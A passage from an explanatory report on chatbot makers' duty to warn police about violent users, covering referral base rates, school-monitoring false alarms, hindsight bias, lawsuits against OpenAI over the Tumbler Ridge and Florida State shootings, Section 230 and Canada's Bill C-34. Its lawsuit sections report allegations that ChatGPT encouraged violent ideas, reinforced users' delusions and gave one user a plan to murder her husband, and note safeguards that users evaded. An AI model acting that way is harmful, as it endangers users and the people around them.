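| Users the software flags | 9 | About 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Users strict reviewers refer | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Users looser reviewers refer | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The share of referrals that are right is:

(b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, the proportion of all users who are planning an attack, s is the proportion of planners whom the company refers, and f is the proportion of harmless users it refers. For the strict reviewers, b is one in a million, s is 0.8 and f is about one in 100,000, so only 7 percent of their referrals are right. These reviewers are very accurate by normal standards, but 93 percent of their referrals are wrong because harmless users outnumber planners by a million to one. For half their referrals to be right,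 they could wrongly refer only eight people out of 10 million.

Reviewers using the looser threshold find nine planners instead of eight, but they also refer 900 more harmless people. That tradeoff matters more to the choice between the two thresholds than the overall accuracy of either.

The extra referrals may still be justified. Suppose that the police stop one in three of the planners they hear about, that an attack kills four people, and that one police visit in 10,000 ends in a death. The 900 extra visits would then cause 0.09 deaths on average, while referring the ninth planner would prevent about 1.3. This estimate leaves out wrongful arrests, frightened families, police time and people who stop confiding in the chatbot, but it shows that a threshold can save lives overall even when more than 99 percent of the referrals it produces are mistaken.

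However, the calculation assumes that the police handle 1,009 reports as well as they handle 108. If the extra reports lowered their success rate from 33 percent to below about 30 percent, the police would stop fewer attacks under the looser threshold than under the strict one, even though the company would refer every planner the software had found. Police capacity, which Laidlaw raised, therefore affects safety too.

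Among the other assumptions, the base rate and the reviewers' skill matter most. If there were 100 planners instead of 10, with the other rates unchanged, 44 percent of the strict referrals and 8 percent of the looser ones would identify actual planners. If strict reviewers recognised only 4 of the original 10 planners, the looser threshold would find five more while referring the same 900 extra harmless people, or 180 for each additional planner found. The software's rate of false flags affects the police less if reviewers can weed them out, but it determines how many harmless users have an employee read their conversations.

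### What attackers reveal beforehand

Researchers call it leakage when an attacker tells someone about an intent to do harm before acting on it. Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, studied 170 people who carried out such shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. They found leakage in 79 cases (46.5 percent), including 12 of the 13 in which the attacker chose a K-12 school. Earlier studies, mostly of fewer attackers, had put the figure between 58 and 87 percent.

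These results give some support to OpenAI's decision to drop the requirement for a target, means and timing. Only 35 of the 79 had spoken specifically about a shooting, while the others had threatened violence in general terms. Peterson and colleagues thought threat assessment focused on specific threats may miss chances to intervene.

They also suggest that the hypothetical software is optimistic. As far as the public record shows, more than half of the 170 attackers had not leaked at all, and only 10 had done so online. The data stop before chatbots became common, so the online share may now be higher. But typing to a chatbot also differs from telling a classmate, because the user may not think of it as telling anyone. In Tumbler Ridge, the most explicit warnings allegedly went to a person, Cody James Bryant, the man charged with conspiracy. Canadaland's *What the FBI Revealed About Tumbler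 Ridge* (2026) reports that he was in daily contact with the attacker for six months.

The study cannot show how reliable a warning is, because it includes only people who went on to kill. It provides evidence about s in the formula, but not about f. To estimate f, researchers would need to follow a large group of people who had said similar things and count how many harmed nobody.

Research on people who kill their partners shows how much definitions and timing matter in setting a threshold for calling the police. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a systematic review, found that killers had announced their intentions in 16 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the study. Some had done so up to two years in advance. Requiring imminent danger would exclude the earliest of these warnings, but without that requirement companies would have to deal with everyone who says such a thing in anger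 over a two-year period.

### False alarms from school software

Schools are one of the few places where we can see what happens when software reads young people's private writing and adults act on the results. In 2025, about 1,500 US school districts used software from the company Gaggle to scan what students write on school accounts for signs that they may hurt themselves or others (Bryan and Lurye, 2025, *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*).

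Records the Associated Press obtained from Lawrence, Kansas, show that Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that school officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including over 200 from homework. One student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health."

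More than a third of Gaggle's alerts were worth attention, a far higher share than the reviewers achieved in the invented example. But Gaggle was looking for problems, such as self-harm, that are much more common among teenagers than planning a massacre, and the officials were deciding only whether an alert deserved a response. School staff also know the students. A chatbot maker that searched only for future attackers should expect a much worse record, even with better software.

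The harm from a false alarm depended heavily on how adults responded. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had been teasing her about her complexion wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says that officers strip-searched the girl and that she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which gave adults little chance to ask what she had meant. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated the message as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment."

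Lurye also described the case of a Florida girl who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company told the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led the authorities to take children for psychiatric examinations without consent 72 times. Some of those children may have been in real danger, but the figures do not show how many.

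Officials in Lawrence said the software had also detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If they were right, the district may reasonably have thought the software was worth the false alarms. Lawrence's staff learned how each alert turned out, so the district could count its errors and adjust the settings to reduce them. OpenAI would need the police to tell it how its referrals turned out.

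### Responses short of the police

A company can set a lower threshold for responses that would do less damage than a police call if the company were wrong about the user.

One possibility is a threat-assessment team, a group with training in mental health and law enforcement that gathers information about a person from several sources before deciding what to do. One of five leaders in the field whom the magazine Mother Jones interviewed said that organisations with a worrying case often think about the consequences of a mistaken report and "talk themselves out of it." Organisations can take a concern to a team even when it falls short of an emergency. The team can also speak to a school or a relative to get some of the context that Diab says a chatbot maker lacks.

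In the invented example, such a team might take all 1,009 of the looser reviewers' referrals, clear 950 of the harmless users and pass the other 59 to the police. The police would hear about all nine planners and only 50 harmless people, so 15 percent of the reports would be right, twice the share under the strict threshold. Strangers would still have asked questions about the 950 cleared users, but the police would not have visited them. The plan also depends on having enough trained people to assess a thousand cases and on the company being able to identify and locate each user.

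Diab considered a national version, a digital safety commission whose specialists would sort companies' reports before the police saw them. He doubted it would solve the problem, because companies would still have to scan millions of conversations and the commission would still receive fragments. He is right about the scanning, but the objection about fragments is weaker if the law lets the commission check a name against police or health records, though many people would find that power more alarming than OpenAI's. Diab preferred that governments, companies, police and health professionals develop voluntary standards together.

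Contacting the family is quicker, and in a case like Tumbler Ridge, relatives could have locked up or removed the guns in the home. But families can be part of the danger, and an alert can reveal more than the company intended. When a school district in Durham, North Carolina, tested Gaggle, an alert about self-harm led to a student being outed to their family, an LGBTQ+ advocate said in an Associated Press article in Newsday. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbot conversations, a US company may also be able to give an adult's conversations to the police in an emergency but not to a worried parent, unless the user has agreed. Letting users name a trusted contact in advance avoids that problem, but someone planning an attack has little reason to name one.

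Referring a user to a crisis line does the least harm if the company has misjudged them. A chatbot could show a helpline number to all 10,009 flagged users without an employee reading their conversations or anyone else finding out. This might reach the right people, because Peterson and colleagues found leakage more often among attackers who had been suicidal or had received counselling. They interpreted the leakage as a cry for help in many cases and warned that criminal charges could make such a crisis worse. However, a determined attacker can ignore a phone number, and the study did not test whether offering help prevents shootings.

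The Tumbler Ridge case showed that a ban alone does little to stop a dangerous user. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that OpenAI's ban looked like an attempt to limit the company's own risk.

### How knowing the outcome changes the judgment

Everyone who criticised or defended OpenAI's June 2025 decision knew what had happened in February 2026. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured its effect on judgments of negligence.

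The researchers randomly assigned 76 Stanford students to three groups. Each student heard a half-hour recording with slides about a city that could pay someone to operate a drawbridge through the winter in case ice or debris got stuck under it and caused a flood.

- The 25 students in the foresight group acted as members of a planning committee and decided whether to hire the operator.
- The 26 in the hindsight group acted as jurors. They heard practically the same evidence, but also learned that the city had not hired anyone and that a flood had damaged a bakery.
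- The remaining 25 heard the trial as well, with the judge warning them about hindsight and asking them to think of other ways events could have turned out.

The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million. The instructions gave all three groups the same test, which judges often use for negligence. At those costs, the precaution was reasonable under the test only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent.

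Only 24 percent of the committee members in the foresight group would have hired the operator, but 57 percent of the jurors, who knew about the flood, held the city liable for not doing so. The judge's warning made almost no difference, with 56 percent of jurors finding the city liable after hearing it and 58 percent without it.

The experiment was small, and the students decided alone, without the discussion a real jury would have. Kamin and Rachlinski also acknowledged that a trial, unlike a planning meeting, may encourage people to look for someone to blame. A later experiment, reported in *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, also found the effect in professional judges. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, was more hopeful than Kamin and Rachlinski about warning jurors, and described promising results from an instruction.

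The drawbridge case is easier than the chatbot case because the students had a cutoff and 60 years of river records. Nobody has told OpenAI's reviewers what probability of an attack justifies a police visit. The public also sees a very skewed sample of the reviewers' decisions. In the invented example, strict reviewers leave one flagged planner alone, and the public hears about that person after the attack but not about the 9,900 harmless users the same reviewers were right to leave alone.

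Hindsight can also make a referral look worse than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski described an earlier experiment in which people sympathised more with someone suing the police over a search if the search had found nothing, although a search's legality does not depend on what it finds. People would probably also judge a company more harshly if it had sent police to the home of a teenager who turned out to be writing a novel, even if the messages had been as alarming as an attacker's.

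People can still give the outcome some weight. *Finding Error*, an article on legal fact-finding, argues that an accident can be real evidence against a defendant who was in a position to know the risk and now has reason not to be fully open about it. That describes OpenAI fairly well. Its staff read the messages, it faces lawsuits over them, and it has not published them. Until it does, outsiders can reasonably suspect that the messages were more alarming than the company's summary suggests, though they cannot infer from one attack how much more.

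### A record made before anyone knows the outcome

Geist thought that OpenAI should be judged on its processes and on whether it followed them. That is fairer than judging it by the deaths, but it is incomplete, because a company can faithfully follow a bad rule. Outsiders have to ask both whether the threshold was reasonable and whether the company applied it properly. To answer without relying on memories that the attack has already coloured, they would need a record from the time of the decision containing:

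1. the threshold then in force, with its date and the reasons for it;
2. the messages the reviewers read, and a note of what they did not know, such as whether the user had access to a gun;
3. each reviewer's own estimate of the danger, written down before the group discussed the case;
4. the responses they considered, including those short of the police, and any disagreement;
5. who made the final decision and why; and
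6. when somebody would look at the case again, and what new information would change the decision.

The separate estimates matter because people can easily misremember how worried they were. In OpenAI's case, they would show whether the employees who wanted to call the police disagreed with the managers about how likely the user was to carry out an attack, or about how likely an attack had to be to justify a call.

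One user's file would still not show whether the threshold was sound. An auditor would also need a random sample of other cases and whatever the police later learned about them. Reviewers who did not know the outcomes could then read the sample, with the attacker's file mixed in, and decide which users to refer to the police. If most reviewers referred the attacker and few other users, the company probably made a mistake. If they also referred hundreds of harmless users, its decision would be much easier to defend.

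Attacks are too rare to test the reviewers' estimates directly. An auditor could instead compare those estimates with more common findings, such as whether the user had a weapon, had chosen a target or needed urgent psychiatric care.

Keeping such records would intrude on the privacy of people who are mostly harmless. A regulator of the kind Owen and Hayes proposed could limit the intrusion by holding the sample itself, restricting who may open it and deleting it after a fixed period.

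Companies may also be reluctant to record doubts that a victim's lawyer could later read to a jury. The threat-assessment leader who spoke to Mother Jones made a related point, asking how it would look if an organisation had documented its concern and the person then killed people. A rule that penalised missing records, whether or not anyone had been hurt, would give companies a reason to keep full records.

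## The lawsuits against OpenAI over violent attacks: 2026

In 2026 victims of two shootings, in Tumbler Ridge and at Florida State University, sued OpenAI in US federal courts. They make two accusations: that OpenAI knew a user was dangerous and told nobody, and that ChatGPT helped the attacker. The Tumbler Ridge families make both, which require different evidence and face different defences. By early December no court appeared to have decided whether OpenAI was liable on either.

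### What the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege

Seven families filed the first suits on April 29 in the federal court for northern California, against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), lists claims for negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, product liability and breaches of California's Unfair Competition Law.

The families allege that in June 2025 OpenAI's safety team concluded that Jesse Van Rootselaar posed a credible and specific threat of gun violence against real people. OpenAI says it did not identify credible and imminent planning in her messages. If the families are right, her case came much closer to OpenAI's threshold than the company has suggested. They also allege that OpenAI did nothing when she continued the same conversations from a second account. OpenAI says it found that account only after the attack.

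On September 2, teachers, students and a principal who were at the school during the attack filed more suits. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the total at 37 claims. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian* (2026), the new plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's public relations officials, including its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, overrode the safety team. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the original decision or that the investigators reported to him. In the statement carried by The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), Kwon did not say who made the decision.

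The answer could affect how much OpenAI has to pay. California allows punitive damages against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in or approved malicious, oppressive or fraudulent conduct. A decision by senior executives to protect the company's image at the expense of lives might meet that standard, but a reviewer's honest mistake would not.

David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, said OpenAI was to blame for the September suits because it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, says it walked away* (2026)). On September 21 the province filed its own suit in the same federal district, also alleging that OpenAI's leaders had rejected an internal recommendation to call the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). Provincial officials had said in July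 that money from a suit would help the town rebuild, including by building a new school (The Standard's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*).

A lawyer who writes the newsletter kylaleelawyer says one reason for the focus on government costs is that British Columbia's law sharply limits what a family can recover for the death of a child. But the province faces an obstacle that the families do not, because US courts often refuse to let governments recover the ordinary cost of public services, such as police and ambulances, from whoever made them necessary.

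### Whether the cases belong in California

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits so that the plaintiffs can bring them in British Columbia. It relies on the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, which lets a US judge decline a case that a foreign court is much better placed to hear. The judge first asks whether the foreign court is available and adequate. If so, the judge weighs practical matters, such as where the witnesses are, and public ones, such as which community has the greater interest in the dispute.

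OpenAI says the police officers, mental health providers and school officials are in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a California court's subpoenas (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026)). It also argues that the shooting raises questions about the province's policing, gun rules, schools and mental health care. The company wrote in a motion that British Columbia's interest in these questions "far outweighs" California's (quoted in Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026)).

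The plaintiffs chose California partly because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. According to Darpan Magazine (2026), one of their law firms said the largest punitive award in Canadian history was $1.5 million. The prospect of lower damages in Canada is unlikely to help them keep the case in California. The US Supreme Court held in *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981) that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less weight than an American plaintiff's, and that less generous law abroad is not usually a reason to keep a case in the US.

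OpenAI's motion is strongest on causation. To decide whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack, a court needs to know what the RCMP would have done, and the witnesses who could testify about that are in Canada. The motion is weaker on OpenAI's decision not to call the police and on ChatGPT's design, since OpenAI has its headquarters in California and much of that evidence is probably there. The province has also weakened OpenAI's argument about local interests by filing its own suit in California.

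If the cases moved to Canada, the plaintiffs would still face courts that are reluctant to impose liability for a failure to act. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty to people injured by a guest who drove home drunk. The court said that a duty to act usually depends on a special link, such as when a defendant invites others into a risk it created or controls, or supervises someone vulnerable. The plaintiffs could argue that a company running a chatbot for profit has created such a risk, but they would be asking a Canadian court to extend the law.

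Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley appears not to have ruled on the motions by December 5. On December 3, she ordered the release of most of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She set the release for December 8 and withheld advice about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation and British Columbia's privacy law as reasons for secrecy, but the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it.

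Corley wrote in the order that the cases depend largely on how ChatGPT answered a user who had said she was under age and had mental health problems. OpenAI's systems therefore had information about Van Rootselaar's age, though that does not prove that the reviewers noticed it. Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, but another court could disagree after fuller argument. The Act's emergency exception does not cover warnings to a parent, a school or an intended victim. If the Act does not apply, it would not stop a chatbot maker from giving such warnings.

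### The Florida State University cases

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026, claiming that ChatGPT helped plan the attack (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Askins brought a separate suit against OpenAI companies and Altman in the Tallahassee division of the federal court (*Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*). The widow of one of the men killed has also sued.

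In September OpenAI asked the court to throw out a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. The company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It would be much harder for OpenAI to deny knowledge in the Tumbler Ridge case, where its staff had read the messages and discussed calling the police. If nobody at OpenAI read the Florida gunman's conversations before the attack, plaintiffs who blame the company for not warning anyone must argue that it should have known what he planned. They can more easily argue that ChatGPT itself helped him, because that claim does not depend on what any employee knew.

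The widow argued in a later court filing that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from the suit (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

Florida's attorney general had separately opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI by May 1, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026), though no charges appear to have followed. In June the state brought a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman, which a federal judge sent back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). The suit is based on consumer protection law, which mainly concerns whether a company deceived its customers or treated them unfairly. Florida may therefore be able to win, as New Mexico did against Meta, without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

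Other suits blame ChatGPT for violence by its users. In December 2025 the estate of 83-year-old Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had strengthened her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself. A suit reported in November 2026 alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a "personalized plan" to murder him (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

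### Whether OpenAI had a duty to act

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must show that OpenAI owed the victims a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused the harm. Duty is the hardest part of the claim that OpenAI failed to warn anyone, because the common law does not normally require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else.

The plaintiffs' best-known precedent is *Tarasoff*, which made therapists an exception. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 US states that require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 that permit them to, and four that recognise no such duty. She thinks the duty could extend to chatbot makers, and might even suit them better in one respect, because they have no confidentiality obligation as strong as the one a therapist breaks by warning a victim. But people tell ChatGPT things they would tell a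 therapist, and a police visit harms them as much as it would harm a therapist's patient, even though the law protects their confidences less.

The harder question is whether OpenAI had a special relationship with Van Rootselaar. A therapist can change a patient's treatment or seek to have the patient confined, while OpenAI could close her account. Courts have already refused to find a special relationship between Facebook and the man who killed Robert Godwin, or between a modelling website and two rapists it allegedly knew about. The plaintiffs can answer that neither of those companies spoke to the attackers. ChatGPT replied to Van Rootselaar repeatedly, allegedly about her mental health and about violence, and OpenAI controlled how it replied. That puts OpenAI closer to a therapist's position than a company that hosts a profile, but still far from treating a patient.

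The lack of a named victim may also be a problem. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood but had not said which one. Within a day, he killed a five-year-old boy. The Supreme Court of California held that the county had no duty to warn about a nonspecific threat against nonspecific victims. Lior notes that courts since *Tarasoff* have differed on how closely a threat must point to a victim. The allegation that OpenAI's reviewers saw a "specific" threat to real people is therefore very important. If Van Rootselaar had identified her old school in June 2025, the people in it would be a much smaller group than all the children in a neighbourhood. According to the FBI, she was still choosing between the school and a mall in January 2026.

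Plaintiffs could instead argue that OpenAI took on a duty when it chose to monitor users for violence. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, deals with people who undertake to provide a service to another that they should recognise as necessary to protect a third person. Someone who performs the service carelessly may be liable to the third person if one of these conditions is met:

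1. the carelessness increased the risk of harm;
2. the defendant had taken over a duty that somebody else owed to the third person; or
3. the harm occurred because somebody relied on the defendant to do the job.

This rule fits OpenAI poorly, though it can easily cover a security company that agrees to guard a building and then leaves a door unlocked. The plaintiffs would first have to say whom OpenAI's monitoring served, since the company could answer that it was enforcing its own rules for its own benefit. On the first condition, courts usually compare the victim's position with what it would have been if the defendant had never undertaken the service. If OpenAI had never monitored anyone, Van Rootselaar would have kept her account and the police would still have heard nothing. On the second, it is difficult to name anyone whose duty OpenAI had taken over. Reliance is also hard to show,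 because OpenAI did not disclose its police referrals until two months after it banned her.

A plaintiff's claim could be stronger with evidence that the police, a school or a parent later relied on OpenAI to warn of danger. The company's promises since February 2026 make such reliance more likely in future cases, but they do not help much in this one.

### Breach, foreseeability and the gunman's own choice

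If OpenAI owed a duty, a jury would have to decide whether a reasonable company would have called the police. The families would point to the employees who wanted to call them, while OpenAI would point to the number of harmless users a lower threshold would have caught. Lior doubts that reviewers at an AI company have the expertise to predict violence, which even trained therapists do badly. That is a good reason not to punish them for every wrong prediction, but it is a weaker defense for managers who allegedly overruled the people trained to make those predictions.

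The date OpenAI changed its referral criteria could matter. Federal courts do not normally let a plaintiff prove negligence by showing that the defendant took a precaution after the injury. The rule exists so that companies will not delay improvements for fear of how they will look at trial. It would not usually cover a change made before the shooting, so if OpenAI loosened its criteria before then, as its February letter suggests, the families could put that change before a jury.

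The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a clear advantage on foreseeability over those who sued after the Buffalo shooting, because OpenAI's own staff discussed whether this user might carry out an attack. Those discussions also weaken the argument that the attacker's decision to kill broke the chain of causation between OpenAI's conduct and the deaths. Under the Restatement, a third person's crime does not break the chain if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. That rule would apply here if OpenAI was negligent in not calling the police, because the purpose of a call would have been to prevent a shooting.

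But the families must also prove that calling the police would have prevented the deaths, usually by showing that this was more likely than not. Suppose a referral in June 2025 would have given the police a 30 percent chance of preventing the attack. That would have been an excellent reason to call, but the families would normally lose because the attack would probably have happened anyway. California courts have generally refused to award damages for a lost chance. The return of the family's guns is therefore likely to be central to the case. If the authorities still had the guns in June and a referral would have stopped their return, the families could have a reasonable claim, unless the evidence shows that she used other weapons or would have found some.

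### Claims that ChatGPT helped

A plaintiff who says that ChatGPT contributed to an attack does not have to begin with the rule that there is no duty to protect strangers, because that rule covers people who fail to help, not people who make a danger worse. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station ran a contest that sent teenagers racing across Los Angeles to find a disc jockey, and one of them forced another driver off the road and killed him. The Supreme Court of California upheld a verdict against the station without requiring a special relationship, because the station had created the risk.

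The Tumbler Ridge families combine the two accusations in their claim for aiding and abetting, which generally requires substantial help and knowledge of the wrong. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Taamneh* is less of an obstacle for them than it was for the victims who sued Twitter, because a chatbot's reply is more than a passive service. The timing may be a bigger problem for the families. Employees learned about Van Rootselaar in June 2025 and closed the account they had reviewed. If the most harmful replies came later, through an account the company says it did not know about, the families would have to show that OpenAI knew what it was helping with at that point, and its knowledge that she had once seemed dangerous may not be enough.

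In their design claims, the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT was defective, for example because it encouraged violent ideas or because its safeguards were too easy to evade. These claims don't require proof that anyone at OpenAI knew of the attacker, but the plaintiffs must show that a chatbot is a product and that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

American product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have usually declined to apply it to the ideas in a book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit rejected a product claim by two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A chatbot is both a piece of engineering and a source of words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the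 product claims proceed as far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

The same First Amendment dispute has now reached the Florida State cases. OpenAI's position has some merit, because the Constitution protects much writing about violence, and people have a right to receive information as well as to publish it. But in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the relatives of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help murderers. OpenAI would not concede that, and it trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for such help. The plaintiffs can reply that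 ChatGPT, unlike a manual, responds to what each user has just told it.

Causation is harder to prove in a design claim than the allegations can make it seem. If ChatGPT only gave an attacker facts he could have found with an ordinary search, he might well have carried out the same attack without it. Encouragement is more distinctive to a chatbot, but its effect is hard to separate from everything else in a person's life. The Buffalo plaintiffs lost partly on causation. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI have a stronger case on causation if the conversations show ChatGPT helping with a particular attack, because they would not have to rely on a general link between using a product and becoming violent.

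### Section 230 and words the chatbot wrote

Section 230 matters much less to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police. A federal court in California would have to follow *Doe v. Internet Brands*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar a failure-to-warn claim. Section 230 could matter more to the claim that ChatGPT's replies helped an attacker.

Section 230 does not protect a service from liability for words it helped to create, and on the most natural reading OpenAI is at least partly responsible for a reply its own system composed. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote the provision, said in 2023 that they did not think it covered generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar that year when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*.

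Supporters of protection argue that a chatbot rearranges what other people have supplied. Its makers train it on text that others wrote, and it replies only when a user asks. Courts have protected search engines that automatically display extracts from other people's websites, and a chatbot that summarises a web page does something similar. They also fear that without protection, companies would make chatbots refuse to discuss medicine, crime or any other subject on which a wrong answer could lead to a lawsuit.

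The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) offers a way to choose between these positions. The court held that a website loses protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com was not protected for requiring users to answer questions about matters such as sex and sexual orientation and then using the answers to match them, but it was protected for what users chose to write in an open comments box. Under this test, OpenAI's argument would be strongest where ChatGPT accurately quoted a page that a user had asked about, and weakest where it composed encouragement or advice for a user's plan, because no third party wrote those words. A user who tricks the chatbot into answering shares the blame for the answer but is not its only author.

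No federal appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers chatbot replies. Conway's ruling in *Garcia* did not settle the question because it dealt with product law and the First Amendment. If courts find that Section 230 does not apply, plaintiffs will no longer face the defence that ended so many cases against platforms before anyone examined the evidence, but they will still have to prove negligence or a defect.

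### Whether liability rewards companies for not looking

OpenAI is defending itself over Tumbler Ridge partly because it checked for dangerous users. If it had never checked, there would have been no meeting for a plaintiff to describe and no recommendation for executives to overrule. The 1995 Prodigy ruling created a similar problem for platforms that moderated content, and Congress passed Section 230 partly to remove it.

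If liability depends only on actual knowledge, a company can lower its legal risk by not looking for dangerous users. In the invented example of 10 million users and 10 planners, a company with strict reviewers finds nine planners, refers eight to the police and could be liable for the one it knew about and left alone. A company that never looks does far less to prevent an attack, but it would not be liable for any of the ten because it didn't know about them.

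Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness now that companies have clear evidence of serious harm. Such a rule would cover a company that switched off its monitoring to avoid learning about a user it already suspected. It is less certain to cover one that never built a monitoring system, or that encrypted conversations so its staff could not read them. In other areas of American law, wilful blindness usually means that the defendant believed a particular fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Knowing that some of a company's millions of users must be dangerous is much vaguer than suspecting a particular fact.

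A company could also keep its software but employ fewer people to read what it flags. Lior describes a suit against Google over the suicide of Jonathan Gavalas, whose father says that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. Edelson PC, which represents the father, alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot had led Gavalas to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport. Companies would have a reason to leave flags unread if a court decided that an automated flag did not count as knowledge. But if every flag counted, they would have a reason to set the software to flag less, because no company could investigate every flag as a therapist would investigate a patient's threat.

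Human review can create legal risk even when the reviewer finds nothing wrong. A woman who sued OpenAI in April 2026 alleges that its system flagged the man she accuses of stalking her for "mass casualty weapons" and that a human reviewer then restored his account. A jury may judge that decision more harshly than a failure to review the flag at all, even though critics of automated moderation usually ask for human review.

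The evidence so far does not show companies avoiding monitoring. The largest platforms still search for child abuse images voluntarily, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the Raine lawsuit and again after Tumbler Ridge. Companies have other reasons to monitor, such as protecting their reputations, responding to government pressure and keeping criminals off their services. But OpenAI has not yet lost a case over what its reviewers knew, and a large verdict could discourage monitoring, especially at smaller companies that attract less public attention.

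Design claims give companies a reason to keep monitoring, because a company that stops is still responsible for what its chatbot writes and loses the information it needs to learn how people get around its safeguards. A court could further reduce the incentive to stop by judging the monitoring as a whole and asking whether the company had a reasonable process and followed it. The company that referred eight of nine planners could then use its record as a defense, which a company that had chosen not to monitor could not do.

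## What governments have proposed for chatbots: 2026

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI are asking courts to decide, after people have died, what a chatbot maker should have done. In 2026, governments also worked on rules that would apply before an attack. Canada's bill would require a chatbot to interrupt a user who says they intend to kill someone, but would let the company decide whether to call the police.

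### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, introduced *Bill C-34* (2026), also called the Safe Social Media Act, in the House of Commons on June 10, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bill would place duties on large social media services and chatbots, and create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to enforce them. According to the law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), it would be among the first Canadian laws to impose safety duties directly on chatbot makers.

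The chatbot rules cover publicly available AI systems that can hold human-like conversations and that a user could treat as a friend, partner or therapist over many sessions. ChatGPT seems to fit, because the rules depend on what a chatbot can do, regardless of what its maker intended. But the government has not yet set the number of users above which the rules apply.

Under Canada's Bill C-34, if a user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person, the chatbot would have to break off immediately and direct the user to a crisis service. The service would have to suit the situation, be available at that moment and let the user talk to a person. The same rule would apply to users who express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) called it "almost certainly a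 direct response" to Tumbler Ridge.

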